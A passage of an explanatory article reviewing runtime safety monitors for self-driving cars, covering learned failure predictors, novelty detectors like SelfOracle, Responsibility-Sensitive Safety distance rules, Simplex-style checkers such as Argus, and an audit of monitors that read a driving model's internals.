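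The motion classifier also performed poorly on left turns. In Germany, these usually cross oncoming traffic, and the failure clips contained the sharpest left turns. But a left turn that is going well can produce much the same motion as one about to go wrong, and only the camera shows the oncoming car.

The image classifier had a different weakness and tended to classify clips with more steering as successes. One classifier can often correct another, which helps explain why combining the inputs works. Kuhn found no clear pattern in the errors that remained after fusion. He expects some failures will always be unpredictable, such as when a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road.

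Kuhn also tested two methods that don't train on failures, using the original set of 2,549 disengagements. One, an ensemble of five networks that predict the steering angle, reached 63.1%, compared with 83.6% for the image classifier on the same set. When predicting seven seconds ahead, the ensemble did no better than chance.

The comparison is uneven, so this result is weaker evidence for learning from failures than it looks. The ensemble measured the uncertainty of steering networks that Kuhn had trained himself, while the failures came from BMW's driving software. There is no particular reason to expect one system to be uncertain just when a different one is about to fail. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well BMW's software could have signalled its own uncertainty.

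### Failures or merely difficult places

The monitor may have learned which places are difficult for any driver, although TUM's announcement says it "knows when and where the cars have weaknesses". Kuhn chose the uneventful clips at random, and most driving is easy. Suppose that 80% of disengagements happen at busy intersections or roadworks, but only 15% of uneventful clips come from such places. A detector of intersections and roadworks would then have a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 15%, without any information about the driving software. These numbers are invented but not far from Kuhn's.

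Several findings suggest that something like this happened. Kuhn and colleagues' paper on late fusion says that the image classifier learns to detect "generally challenging situations such as crowded intersections", while sudden braking or swerving just before a failure shows up in the car's motion. In the dissertation, maps of the image areas that most influenced the classifiers highlight traffic lights, the cars ahead and a crane at a construction site, which are reasonable things to pay attention to but are features of the place.

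The timing also helps to separate the two explanations. On average, the cars began to brake about six seconds before a disengagement and slowed noticeably in the last three. A window that ends seven seconds before a disengagement should contain little of this braking, yet the motion classifier still detected more than 75% of failures from it, probably by picking up the lower speeds of busy streets. Its accuracy rose over the last three seconds, when it could detect braking that was already under way. An attentive driver would learn little from an alarm at that stage, though it could still help someone who is looking at a phone.

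The planned paths are the best evidence that the monitor learned something about the driving software. A plan that keeps switching between left and right is a sign of trouble in that software, wherever the car is. Kuhn measured how sharply the plans curved by averaging the angles between their successive points. The average was about 25° in uneventful clips and above 45° in the last four seconds before a disengagement. Planned paths were also more useful than motion when the disengagement was at least three seconds away. But plans are bound to curve more in city traffic than on an open road, so part of the difference in curvature may come from the location.

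A better test would compare disengagements with uneventful trips through the same intersections. If the monitor could still tell them apart, it would have learned more than the location. Keeping some places out of the training data would also help. Kuhn divides the clips into training and test sets but doesn't mention separating them by place. BMW's cars drove around Munich for months, so the same junction could easily appear in both sets. A third option is to try the monitor on different driving software. If it predicted that software's failures equally well, it would mostly have learned which scenes are hard.

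A detector of difficult places might still be useful, since a car could slow down before each one. But a map of past disengagements could identify many of the same places more simply. Neither would help much with failures in places that look easy, such as a freeway where a lane has closed overnight.

### Other ways to learn from failures

Hecker and colleagues assumed that failures cluster in difficult places. Their monitor predicted "scene drivability", meaning how easy a scene is for a particular driving model. They split around 150,000 short sequences from drives in Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained a driving model on the first part, trained the monitor on that model's errors in the second, and tested both on the third. The monitor needed separate data because a driving model makes unusually few errors on its own training data. A monitor trained on those errors would underestimate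 how often the model fails on new data.

Hecker and colleagues did not need disengagements, because they defined failure as a departure from what the human driver did. In the loosest of their three versions, the monitor had to predict whether either of these conditions would be met at any point in the next two seconds:

|predicted steering angle − human steering angle| ≥ 10°

|predicted speed − human speed| ≥ 5 km/h

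The strictest definition of failure used thresholds of 5° and 2 km/h. With this definition, any recording of human driving can supply failures, even one made before a self-driving car exists. However, two good drivers may handle the same bend differently, so a departure from one of them isn't necessarily a mistake. The driving model also had no route to follow, so it couldn't predict which way the human would turn at an intersection. Hecker and colleagues acknowledge that this was largely why it failed there so often. Their monitor could therefore predict failures by learning to recognise intersections, even though a simple navigation system would have prevented many of those failures.

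To test the monitor, they handed the scenes with the highest failure scores to the human and counted the remaining failures. This worked better than handing over at regular intervals or using dropout sampling to decide when to hand over. With the human driving 25% of the time, they report a safety gain over regular handovers of 154% for the loosest definition of failure but only 19% for the strictest. They suspect that the strictest definition picks up too much noise from small steering movements. Both gains also require the human to do a lot of the driving.

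Lex Fridman and colleagues took a different approach with Tesla's Autopilot in work published in 2019. According to Kuhn, they ran a second steering network in parallel with Autopilot and predicted a disengagement when the two differed by more than a set threshold. These predictions were 90% accurate five seconds ahead. The monitor doesn't have to learn what a failure looks like, since recorded disengagements only help to set the threshold.

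That figure is slightly higher than Kuhn's 89.1%, but the two aren't comparable, because Autopilot was a driver-supervised system for highways and BMW's prototypes also drove in cities. When Kuhn rebuilt the disagreement method and applied it to BMW's recordings, its accuracy was 56.6%, barely better than guessing. His steering network had much less training data than the original, but its average error was similar (1.2 compared with 1.1), so poor steering predictions are unlikely to be the main reason for the low accuracy. Perhaps disagreement is more informative on a highway, where there is usually one sensible way to steer. In a city, two competent models can often choose different paths, and they can also agree on the steering while the car fails to brake.

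D2MON's monitor can also brake hard when it predicts danger. It runs in a simulator alongside Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Zhang and colleagues had no archive of real failures, so they used a search program that keeps changing the behaviour of other vehicles until Apollo causes a crash. The program found nine crashes in ten hours, which they sorted into two groups. They then varied the other vehicles' speeds by 10% to produce about 500 crashes in each group.

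The monitor looks at 1.25 seconds of traffic and predicts whether the next two seconds will be dangerous. Apollo caused a crash in 313 of 500 trials without the monitor and in 3 of 500 with it. These trials measured the most important outcome, whether an alarm and its fallback prevent crashes. Zhang and colleagues also trained the monitor on near misses, in which a crash almost happened but the drive continued normally. Near misses could teach a monitor to distinguish a failure from a merely difficult situation, and random clips of uneventful driving contain few of them.

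However, this result doesn't show that the monitor can recognise new kinds of crash. All the recorded crashes were variations on nine originals on a simple two-lane road, and the test examples came from the same two groups as the training examples. The study also counts a crash only if the front of the self-driving car hits the rear of another vehicle. This excludes crashes where the car brakes hard and the driver behind runs into it, which are the most obvious danger of a monitor that brakes too often.

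These monitors also share a practical problem, which is that they don't explain their alarms. Hecker and colleagues found it hard to work out why their monitor considered a scene hazardous, and suggest that even a brief reason such as "road getting too narrow" would confuse drivers less. One solution is to learn a readable rule in place of a neural network. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with terms for "always" and "at some point" within a given period. For example, a rule might raise an alarm if two conditions are met:

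- The planned path has curved by more than 40° throughout the last two seconds.
- The speed has fallen below 20 km/h at some point in the last three seconds.

A program learns a rule of this kind by trying different conditions, periods and thresholds on recorded drives and keeping the combination that best separates failures from successes. The rule can also give the margin by which a condition held. If the lowest curvature in those two seconds was 43°, the first condition held by 3°. Engineers can read the rule before it goes into a car, and they would probably notice at once if it amounted to "slow cars are about to fail", as Kuhn's motion classifier had learned.

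Such a rule has to rely on a few quantities that people can name, which may make it less accurate. Kuhn's work with planned paths gives some idea of how much accuracy might be lost, although he didn't use temporal logic. A simple classifier that used only the curvature and length of a single planned path reached an AUROC of 0.72. An LSTM that tracked the same two values over time reached 0.78, and one that used the complete paths reached 0.87. This suggests that the complete paths contained a good deal of useful information that the two measurements left out.

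### From recordings to the road

These results date from 2018 to 2022, and the driving models they concern are older still, so they are useful evidence about the method but can't show how well a monitor would predict a current driving model's failures. The tests were also limited in kind. Zhang and colleagues ran a closed-loop test only in a simulator, while Kuhn and Hecker and colleagues used recordings from real roads but ran only open-loop tests.

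Computing time is unlikely to prevent a road test, since Kuhn's complete monitor needs about 69 of the 100 milliseconds available for each prediction on his test hardware. But Kuhn notes in his dissertation that a developer must drive for months and collect many disengagements before training the monitor, which is difficult without a fleet like BMW's. The developer may also have to repeat some of this work when a new release of the driving model fails in different ways.

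Another limitation is that the monitor depends on past failures. According to TUM's announcement, it can predict a situation only if similar ones have occurred before. Kuhn makes the same point about a related monitor, which predicts where a perception model will mislabel part of an image. It beat dropout sampling and ensembles on average, but did worse on rare types of object, for which it had few examples. He therefore recommends combining monitors that learn from failures with other methods.

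Kuhn's next step would be to put the monitor in a car and have the car drive more cautiously when the failure probability rises. The monitor could then check whether the change had lowered the probability. A trial could show whether seven seconds is enough to prevent a failure, and whether drivers respond to the warnings or learn to ignore them.

Letting the monitor slow the car would also make the monitor harder to score. Researchers can check a recording to see whether a disengagement followed the alarm. But if the car slows down after an alarm and nothing happens, the monitor may have prevented a failure or raised a false alarm. The developer could tell the two apart by running the monitor silently in some cars, with a safety driver ready to take over, and comparing their disengagements with those of cars in which the monitor can act.

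## The case for monitors that need no failure data

Kuhn's monitor needed thousands of recorded disengagements, and it can only predict failures that resemble them. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) argue in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* that a monitor has to work without failure data. They reason that developers can't know unexpected conditions in advance, because developers who did would have used them to train a better driving model. This argument doesn't account for failures that developers know about but haven't managed to fix, though it is hard to dispute for dangers that no car in the fleet has met.

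There are two ways to build such a monitor. A novelty detector learns what normal driving looks like and flags anything different. A rule-based checker tests each planned movement against engineers' written definition of safe driving.

### Learning what normal driving looks like

Stocco and colleagues built SelfOracle, an early novelty detector for driving. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the network has to learn what its training images have in common. If they all show sunny roads, it learns to rebuild sunny roads well but does badly with a dark road in heavy rain.

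During a drive, SelfOracle rebuilds each image from the car's centre camera and measures how far the result is from the original. This is the reconstruction error:

e = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here N is the number of values in the image (usually three colour values per pixel), xᵢ is an original value and x′ᵢ is the rebuilt one. If the autoencoder rebuilds a tiny image with the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the error is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.007. If it returns 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the error is about 0.137.

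SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a curve to the distribution of errors from normal driving and finding the value that only a chosen share of normal images, such as 5%, should exceed. The developer can therefore set the expected false alarm rate for normal driving without any failure data. On the road, SelfOracle averages the latest errors and compares the average with the threshold, much as Kuhn's monitor smooths its predictions.

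For the test, Stocco and colleagues trained three driving models to steer around three simulated tracks until each could complete several laps without trouble. They then ran 72 simulations, most of them with darkness, rain, snow or fog that the models had never encountered, and recorded every crash and every departure from the road. An alarm counted only if it came more than four seconds before the failure. One of the two best versions of SelfOracle had these results:

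| Normal images expected above the threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate in normal conditions | False alarm rate in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction reports a 1% false alarm rate alongside the 77% detection rate, but the detailed results show a false alarm rate of 4.6% at that setting. In altered conditions, only 28% of the alarms at that setting came before a failure.

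SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because they made the weather worse gradually, so the images were already unusual long before the car left the road. SelfOracle may largely have detected bad weather, much as Kuhn's monitor may have detected difficult places.

The test also suited the method because rain and darkness change the whole image, while many dangers change only a small part of it. Suppose a dog covers 0.5% of the image and the autoencoder reconstructs its pixels with ten times the usual error. The average error for the image rises by 4.5%, which could easily pass for normal variation.

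### Strange scenes and wrong decisions

A driving model can handle a strange scene well. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that sorts small photos into categories such as cats, trucks and ships. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original photos. When the researchers brightened them, accuracy fell to 80.4% at a moderate setting and 37.9% at the strongest. A novelty detector that flagged every moderately brightened photo would reject about four correct answers for each wrong one. A car with such a detector might slow down on every snowy street after the first snowfall, even if its driving model handled snow well.

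The opposite error, a missed failure, is more dangerous. A driving model may misjudge the speed of an oncoming car even at a junction that looks like thousands of others in its training data. A novelty detector is unlikely to raise an alarm because the scene is familiar. The SelfOracle test was unlikely to reveal this problem because its driving models already performed well in familiar conditions.

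Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a neural network's errors even a perfect novelty detector would miss. They knew which test images were unusual, so they simulated a detector that flagged exactly those. They tested it on 27 sets of unusual images with two networks each. Some sets showed objects that fit none of the network's categories, which should be the easiest case for a novelty detector. In at least half of those tests, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

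The 7% comes from image classifiers, so it doesn't apply directly to driving. A novelty detector could well miss a larger share of errors on the road, because that share depends on how rare unusual scenes are. Suppose a network gets 6% of ordinary images wrong and fails on every unusual one. With 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect novelty detector misses 600 of 10,600 errors, or about 6%. With 10,000 ordinary images and only 100 unusual ones, it misses 600 of 700, or about 86%.

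Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, whatever method it uses. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to camera-guided landing, takes the same view and treats novelty as at best a rough proxy for error.

In another experiment, Guérin and colleagues trained a simple novelty detector twice, once on all the network's training images and once without those the network had misclassified. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average detection rate from 75% to 77% and left the share of correct alarms at 68%. The gain is small, but it suggests that even a monitor built on normal data can, like a learned monitor, benefit from a record of the model's mistakes.

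Novelty detectors have uses besides predicting failures. Hodge and colleagues reviewed what they can contribute to a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Before training, a detector can help show that the data cover the planned driving conditions and contain little irrelevant material. During testing, it can identify areas where the model has learned too little, and its results can be part of the release criteria. On the road, it can detect that the car has left the conditions for which the safety case holds. It can also detect slower changes, such as a new road layout, and prompt the developer to retrain.

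Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". They note that the hardest inputs to detect are those close to the training data, since a new object can share its shape or texture with a familiar one. This may make it hard to detect an overturned truck, Ferreira and colleagues' example of a familiar object in an unusual position. A novelty detector can therefore support the claim that a car is in familiar conditions, but the developer needs other evidence that the car drives well in them.

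### A rule for following distance

Rule-based checkers start from what the car is about to do. The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They begin by arguing against relying on driving data. They estimate that human driving causes about one death per million hours and think society will expect a self-driving car to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the developer would have to start again after every change to the planning software. The 271.3 million miles in Waymo's crash comparison are less than 1% of that distance.

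The alternative in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is to define safe driving mathematically and prove that the car's plans meet the definition. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop others from hitting it.

The central rule concerns the distance to the car in front. The car behind must be able to stop in time even if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The formula, which also appears in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), is:

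d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

- d is the minimum safe distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the braking that the rear car will at least apply after responding.
- b_max is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

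The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, pessimistically assuming it is still accelerating. The third is the rear car's braking distance. The last is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s², a minimum braking of 4 m/s² and a maximum braking of 8 m/s². The safe distance is then:

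d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

If the gap shrinks below 56.5 metres, RSS requires the car to make a "proper response", which here means braking at 4 m/s² or more after the response time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of RSS using formal proofs, also covers cars driving towards each other in the same lane, where both share responsibility for avoiding a collision.

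The proof is only as reliable as the chosen values. With a response time of half a second, the safe distance in the example drops to about 40 metres. If worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the safe distance rises to about 77 metres, so a car that keeps 56.5 metres could hit the one in front without breaking its own rule. Very cautious values, however, would make the car obstruct traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want developers and regulators to settle the values together.

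RSS also defines safety in terms of responsibility, which isn't always the same as avoiding harm. When cars have a green light at a crossing, RSS allows a car to assume that a waiting pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible under RSS. A careful human driver might have slowed down after noticing that the pedestrian was looking at a phone.

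### A complex driver and a simple checker

A checker of this kind can work with almost any driving model, because it needs the planned movement but not the reasoning behind it. Engineers have long divided the work this way. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the system is about to leave its safe limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) takes this architecture as its starting point.

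Safety engineer Philip Koopman and others favour such a pairing for self-driving cars. The main argument is that nobody can fully verify a network with millions of weights, but a checker can be small enough to test thoroughly. If the checker stops every dangerous plan, the driving model can make mistakes without endangering anyone. Ferreira and colleagues likewise consider simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors because it makes them reliable. The checker also doesn't need replacing when the driving model is retrained, whereas a learned monitor may need new failure data.

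The design is already in use on public roads. Waymo says its cars have an onboard validation layer that checks the paths its driving model generates.

Argus, a research system from Fudan University, gives a more detailed picture. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, designed it for end-to-end driving models. It has three parts:

- **The hazard monitor** uses a top-down map of the scene, built from camera images, to predict where the car and other road users will be over the next three seconds. It looks for overlaps between their outlines, and enlarges the outlines the further ahead it predicts, to allow for errors. It also checks for missed stop signs or red lights and for a car that has stalled in a dangerous place.
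- **The takeover gate** keeps a short history of these checks. It takes control from the driving model when enough recent checks have found a hazard, and returns control only after an unbroken run of safe results.
- **The hazard mitigator** drives in the meantime. It plots a route around fixed obstacles and sets the speed with a standard formula for following other vehicles.

Wang and colleagues tested Argus in simulation with three end-to-end driving models. Argus prevented 64.38% of safety violations and raised the driving score by an average of 150.30%. This score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations. The scores could rise that much only because they started low, so a better driving model would have less to gain. In one of the two benchmarks, Argus also had perfect information about its surroundings.

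Argus's takeovers scored 0.899 on F3, an accuracy measure that gives far more weight to catching hazards than to avoiding false alarms. A system that caught 95% of hazards would get that score if about 39% of its takeovers were unnecessary. The score is therefore a poor guide to how often Argus would interrupt a normal drive.

A plan can also be wrong without bringing the car near anything. Waymo's cars drove between cones into closed lanes, and a distance rule would not have flagged this as long as the lanes were empty. Tsai and Hariri address this type of failure with a checker that takes the whole trip into account. Before the car carries out a command, the checker simulates the next several steps and tests whether the car would stay clear of other vehicles and forbidden areas and could still reach its required stops with the remaining fuel. If not, it rejects the command and makes the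 car slow down and stay in its lane.

They tested it in a simple highway simulator by feeding the car faulty commands, with 108 runs for each method:

| Checker | Successful trips | Faults detected | Runs entering a forbidden area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Trip rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Trip rules, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

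The Simplex version could not detect any of these faults because it didn't check for them. The checker in the third row detected 41% of the faults but didn't improve the success rate, because it often detected them too late for the car to recover. The fourth checker had a higher success rate because it looked ahead, though it still missed about four in ten faults.

This result has limited relevance to Waymo's closed lanes, because the simulated checker had the locations of the forbidden areas, while Waymo's cars may have failed to recognise the construction zones.

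A checker can also make driving worse. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a driving model that takes written instructions along with sensor data. They improved the instructions, for example by linking a left turn to a pedestrian in its path, and the driving score rose by 31.1%. They then added a simple checker meant to catch the car heading in the wrong direction near junctions. It detected no conflicts on the 16 test routes, but the driving score fell when they used it with the improved instructions. The checker limited the car's controls even when it found nothing wrong, which cut short some manoeuvres the car needed to avoid obstacles. Developers therefore have to test the driving model and the checker together, even when the checker is simple.

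### Objects that perception never reports

Most of these checkers depend on perception to identify what is on the road. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often assume that its perception of the surroundings is correct.

Suppose a truck has stopped in the lane and the car from the earlier example approaches at 20 m/s. With v_f at zero, the safe distance is 81.5 metres, so the checker would require braking once the gap fell below that. But if perception never reports the truck, the formula has no front car to include, and the checker approves the plan to continue at 20 m/s. Its calculation is correct for the empty road it was given. The enlarged outlines in Argus allow for an object reported slightly out of place, but they don't help here because perception hasn't reported the truck at all.

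Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose addressing this problem with redundant sensing, in which at least two independent subsystems can detect any object. If each subsystem misses one object in 10,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same object only once in 100 million cases. But errors are often related. Heavy fog can affect cameras and lidar at the same time, and two networks can share a gap in their training data.

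Redundant sensors also don't help when a child is hidden behind a parked car, because the parked car blocks every sensor's view. A checker could assume that someone is about to run out of every hidden space, but the car would then have to crawl past every row of parked cars, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this as far too defensive. They want the rules to include reasonable assumptions about what might be hidden, which means accepting some risk that the assumptions are wrong.

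Another option is to give the checker a simple sensor of its own. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. This works without machine learning, so a perception model's error can't make the checker miss an obstacle. In traffic, though, a laser alone can't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow down a little. A checker that stopped for both would make the car almost unusable. To tell them apart, the checker needs its own perception model, which can also fail.

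## Whether a monitor sees what the driving model misses

Giving a monitor its own perception model helps only to the extent that the two models fail in different scenes. Suppose the driving model misses 2% of pedestrians and the monitor misses 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian 0.1% of the time. If the monitor misses half of the pedestrians that the driving model misses, that rises tenfold to 1%. The monitor detects 95% of all pedestrians in both cases, so its average accuracy doesn't show how much its errors overlap with the driving model's.

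A developer therefore needs to know how the monitor performs when the driving model is failing:

P(undetected failure) = P(driving model fails) × P(monitor misses the failure, given that the driving model fails)

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes scoring a monitor together with the model it watches. The main measure, safety gain, is how much safer the model is with the monitor than without it. The other two are the hazard that remains with the monitor in place and the availability lost by using it.

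### Shared blind spots

A driving model and its monitor have a shared blind spot when the model fails and the monitor misses the failure for the same reason, often because both depend on the same sensors. For example, light fog can hide a distant truck while the road nearby still looks clear. The driving model then classifies the lane as empty, and a monitor that judges visibility from the same image may not flag a problem.

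This could be part of the problem with Tesla's warning for glare and fog, which NHTSA is investigating. Another possible cause is a threshold that makes the warning come too late.

A different type of sensor can help with fog or a broken camera, but it can't remove every shared blind spot. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer images that then has to detect people in winter clothes. A backup camera would show the same unfamiliar clothes, and a monitor also trained on summer images might miss the person too. They suggest that detecting faces might work better than detecting whole bodies. A face-detecting monitor would have trouble with people facing away, but its weaknesses would at least differ from the driving model's.

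Labels can create a blind spot that is even harder to notice. Researchers usually check whether a planned path would have caused a collision by comparing it with the objects that annotators marked in the recording. If the annotators didn't mark a ladder on the road, a path over it counts as safe. The driving model and the monitor both learn from that label, and a test that uses the same labels will count both as correct.

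A monitor that shares the driving model's sensors and training data can still be useful if it learns to recognise signs of failure that the driving model doesn't act on. Some researchers look for these signs inside the driving model.

### Access to the driving model's internals

An internal monitor reads the driving model's intermediate representations, the numbers that pass between its layers before it produces a path. These numbers may contain signs of trouble that the path doesn't reveal. For instance, the model might respond weakly to a half-hidden cyclist and still plan as if the lane were empty.

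Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) argue in *ThirdEye* that a monitor needs access to the driving model because camera images alone can't show that the model is badly trained. On a familiar road in sunshine, the images look normal even if the model is about to miss a bend. Their monitor, ThirdEye, uses attention maps, which show how much the steering angle would change if each pixel changed slightly. During normal driving, the map highlights the edges of the road. Shortly before a failure, it may also highlight much of the background. One of the best versions of ThirdEye measures how much the map changes from one frame to the next and raises an alarm when the change is unusually large.

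The monitor ThirdEye was tested on 349 failures in a simulator. About a third happened in bad weather or poor light. The rest happened in sunshine, with driving models that had been given deliberate faults, such as wrong labels in their training data. Three seconds before a failure, one version of ThirdEye predicted all the failures of the faulty models, while the novelty detector SelfOracle predicted 54%. In moderately bad weather, ThirdEye predicted 94% of failures and SelfOracle 93%.

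This pattern fits the argument, since access to the model's internals helped most when the images were ordinary. But SelfOracle uses only the images, not the steering. A faulty model might steer erratically before it leaves the road, and a monitor that tracked the steering could detect this without internal access. The test therefore shows that attention maps are more informative than images alone, but not that a monitor needs them.

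*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RiskMonitor, a small network trained to recognise a planner's unsafe plans. The researchers compared the planned path in each recorded scene with where other road users actually went, and labelled the plan a collision if any road user would have come within a metre of the car. The network learned to predict this label from the planner's tokens, which are its internal summaries of its own plan and of each road user. A second version, RiskMonitor-G, also receives the paths the planner predicts for the other road users.

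They compared both versions with a simple rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps any predicted path. This rule inherits the planner's mistakes. If the planner wrongly predicts that a van will stay parked, it may plan to drive past, and the rule will find no overlap.

For a planner called VAD, about 72% of the rule's alarms were correct at a threshold where it found 30% of collisions, compared with 63% for RiskMonitor-G. At a threshold where it found 70% of collisions, only 11% of its alarms were correct, compared with 37% for RiskMonitor-G. The rule works well when the planner has predicted the conflict but still planned a path through it. It can't rank the remaining plans, because it gives them all a score of zero.

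RiskMonitor learned which plans tend to go wrong even when the predicted paths don't overlap. For VAD, the version that reads only tokens reached an AUROC of 0.851 and RiskMonitor-G reached 0.907, compared with 0.716 for the rule. An ensemble of five retrained versions of VAD, voting with the same rule, reached only 0.700, which fits the concern that networks with the same design and training data make the same mistakes. The tokens' advantage was less certain for another planner, UniAD, where the token-only version scored 0.824 and the rule 0.786, a difference that could be due to chance.

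Xiong and colleagues also used the monitor to trigger braking. In simulated emergencies built from real street scenes, UniAD collided in 63.9% of runs. Braking to a standstill whenever RiskMonitor-G predicted a high risk reduced the rate to 23.7%, and doing the same with the token-only version reduced it to 26.5%. This is good evidence that the alarms can come early enough to be useful. However, the runs were all dangerous scenarios, and the collision rate doesn't count unnecessary stops.

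### An audit of internal monitors

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests whether access to a driving model's internals gives a monitor information it can't get from outside the model. It compares a monitor trained on the internals, one trained on outside information such as the model's outputs, and one trained on both. If the internals contain extra information, the monitor trained on both should outperform the one trained on outside information alone.

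The first test used LaneSegNet, a model that draws a map of nearby lanes from seven cameras. A frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes were on average more than half a metre from the true ones. The internal monitor reached an AUROC of 0.780. A monitor that used only 167 measurements of the finished map, such as the model's confidence and the curvature of the lanes, reached 0.825. The monitor that combined both sources reached 0.811.

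The fall from 0.825 to 0.811 could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the change (−0.035 to +0.008) includes zero. When Advani and colleagues repeated the training five times, the average change was +0.006 (interval −0.016 to +0.027). They therefore report no "statistically resolved" gain. The internals might still help a little, but a large benefit is unlikely with monitors of this kind.

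They then tested VAD, the planner that RiskMonitor also used. VAD plans the next three seconds as a path of six points. The outside monitor received just 24 numbers, which described the car's state, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. The internal monitor received 512. The table gives the AUROC for six definitions of failure:

| What counts as a failure | Internals | Outside information | Both |
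|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path more than 2 m from the human's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a collision that the human avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to one side of the human's path after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading more than 10° from the human's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | not listed |
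| Touching the road boundary where the human did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The outside monitor did better than the internal one in five of the six cases and about equally well in the other. Adding the internals never produced a clear gain and often lowered the score slightly, possibly because a small network with another 512 inputs has more chances to learn accidental patterns.

For most of these definitions, the outside monitor has an advantage because it has access to the planned path, and the label depends on the distance between that path and the human's. It might learn, for example, that VAD's plans are usually wrong when they are unusually fast, without any information about danger in the scene. Advani and colleagues call this potentially circular.

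The last two definitions test for this circularity. The outside monitor has no information about the positions of other road users or the shape of the road, so neither label can be computed directly from its inputs. It still matched the internal monitor for close passes and beat it for the road boundary, so circularity can't explain the whole result. The test is less complete for close passes because, without a monitor that uses both sources, we can't rule out that each contains information the other lacks.

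Close passes are also the definition nearest to a crash, and neither monitor predicted them well. The internals may therefore add little to the outside information, which is hardly enough on its own.

The average score for detecting heading errors can mislead, because VAD's heading is wrong much more often in turns than on straight roads, and a monitor can score well simply by recognising turns. The driving command alone reached an AUROC of 0.795 for this reason. Among sharply curved paths, where the errors were most common, every monitor was close to chance. The BMW monitor may similarly have learned to recognise difficult places.

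The audit also shows that a comparison can easily favour internal monitors when the alternative is given too few inputs. Under the definition that includes collisions, the internal monitor had an AUROC of 0.844. The car's state and the command gave 0.753, and the planned path and the command gave 0.815. Only the combination of all three inputs exceeded the internal monitor, at 0.900. A researcher who had tried only the weaker combinations would have concluded that internal access was worth having. ThirdEye's comparison with a monitor that sees only images has this weakness.

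Advani and colleagues studied only two models and deliberately kept their monitors simple. RiskMonitor's results suggest that a more elaborate monitor can extract more information from a driving model's internals. On the same planner and the same collection of recordings, its token-only version scored 0.851 for plans that came within a metre of another road user, compared with 0.705 in the audit. The two studies define a close pass somewhat differently, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

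However, RiskMonitor improved again when it received the predicted paths, which are planner outputs. Its results and the audit both indicate that outputs contain useful information that a monitor may fail to extract from the internals. They differ more on how useful the internals are. A developer who already has access to the internals has little reason not to try them, but should first build the best possible monitor without them.

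The audit also provides little evidence about objects and lanes that the driving model misses completely. In the LaneSegNet test, the error is averaged only over predicted lanes that match a real one, so a lane that the model fails to draw doesn't add to it. The researchers also left out frames in which no lanes matched. In the VAD test, the monitors got all their information about the scene from VAD itself. If a pedestrian leaves no trace in the model's internals or its plan, none of these monitors can detect the pedestrian. A monitor that reads the camera images separately, as BMW's did, might.

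### Checking a plan against the model's stated reasoning

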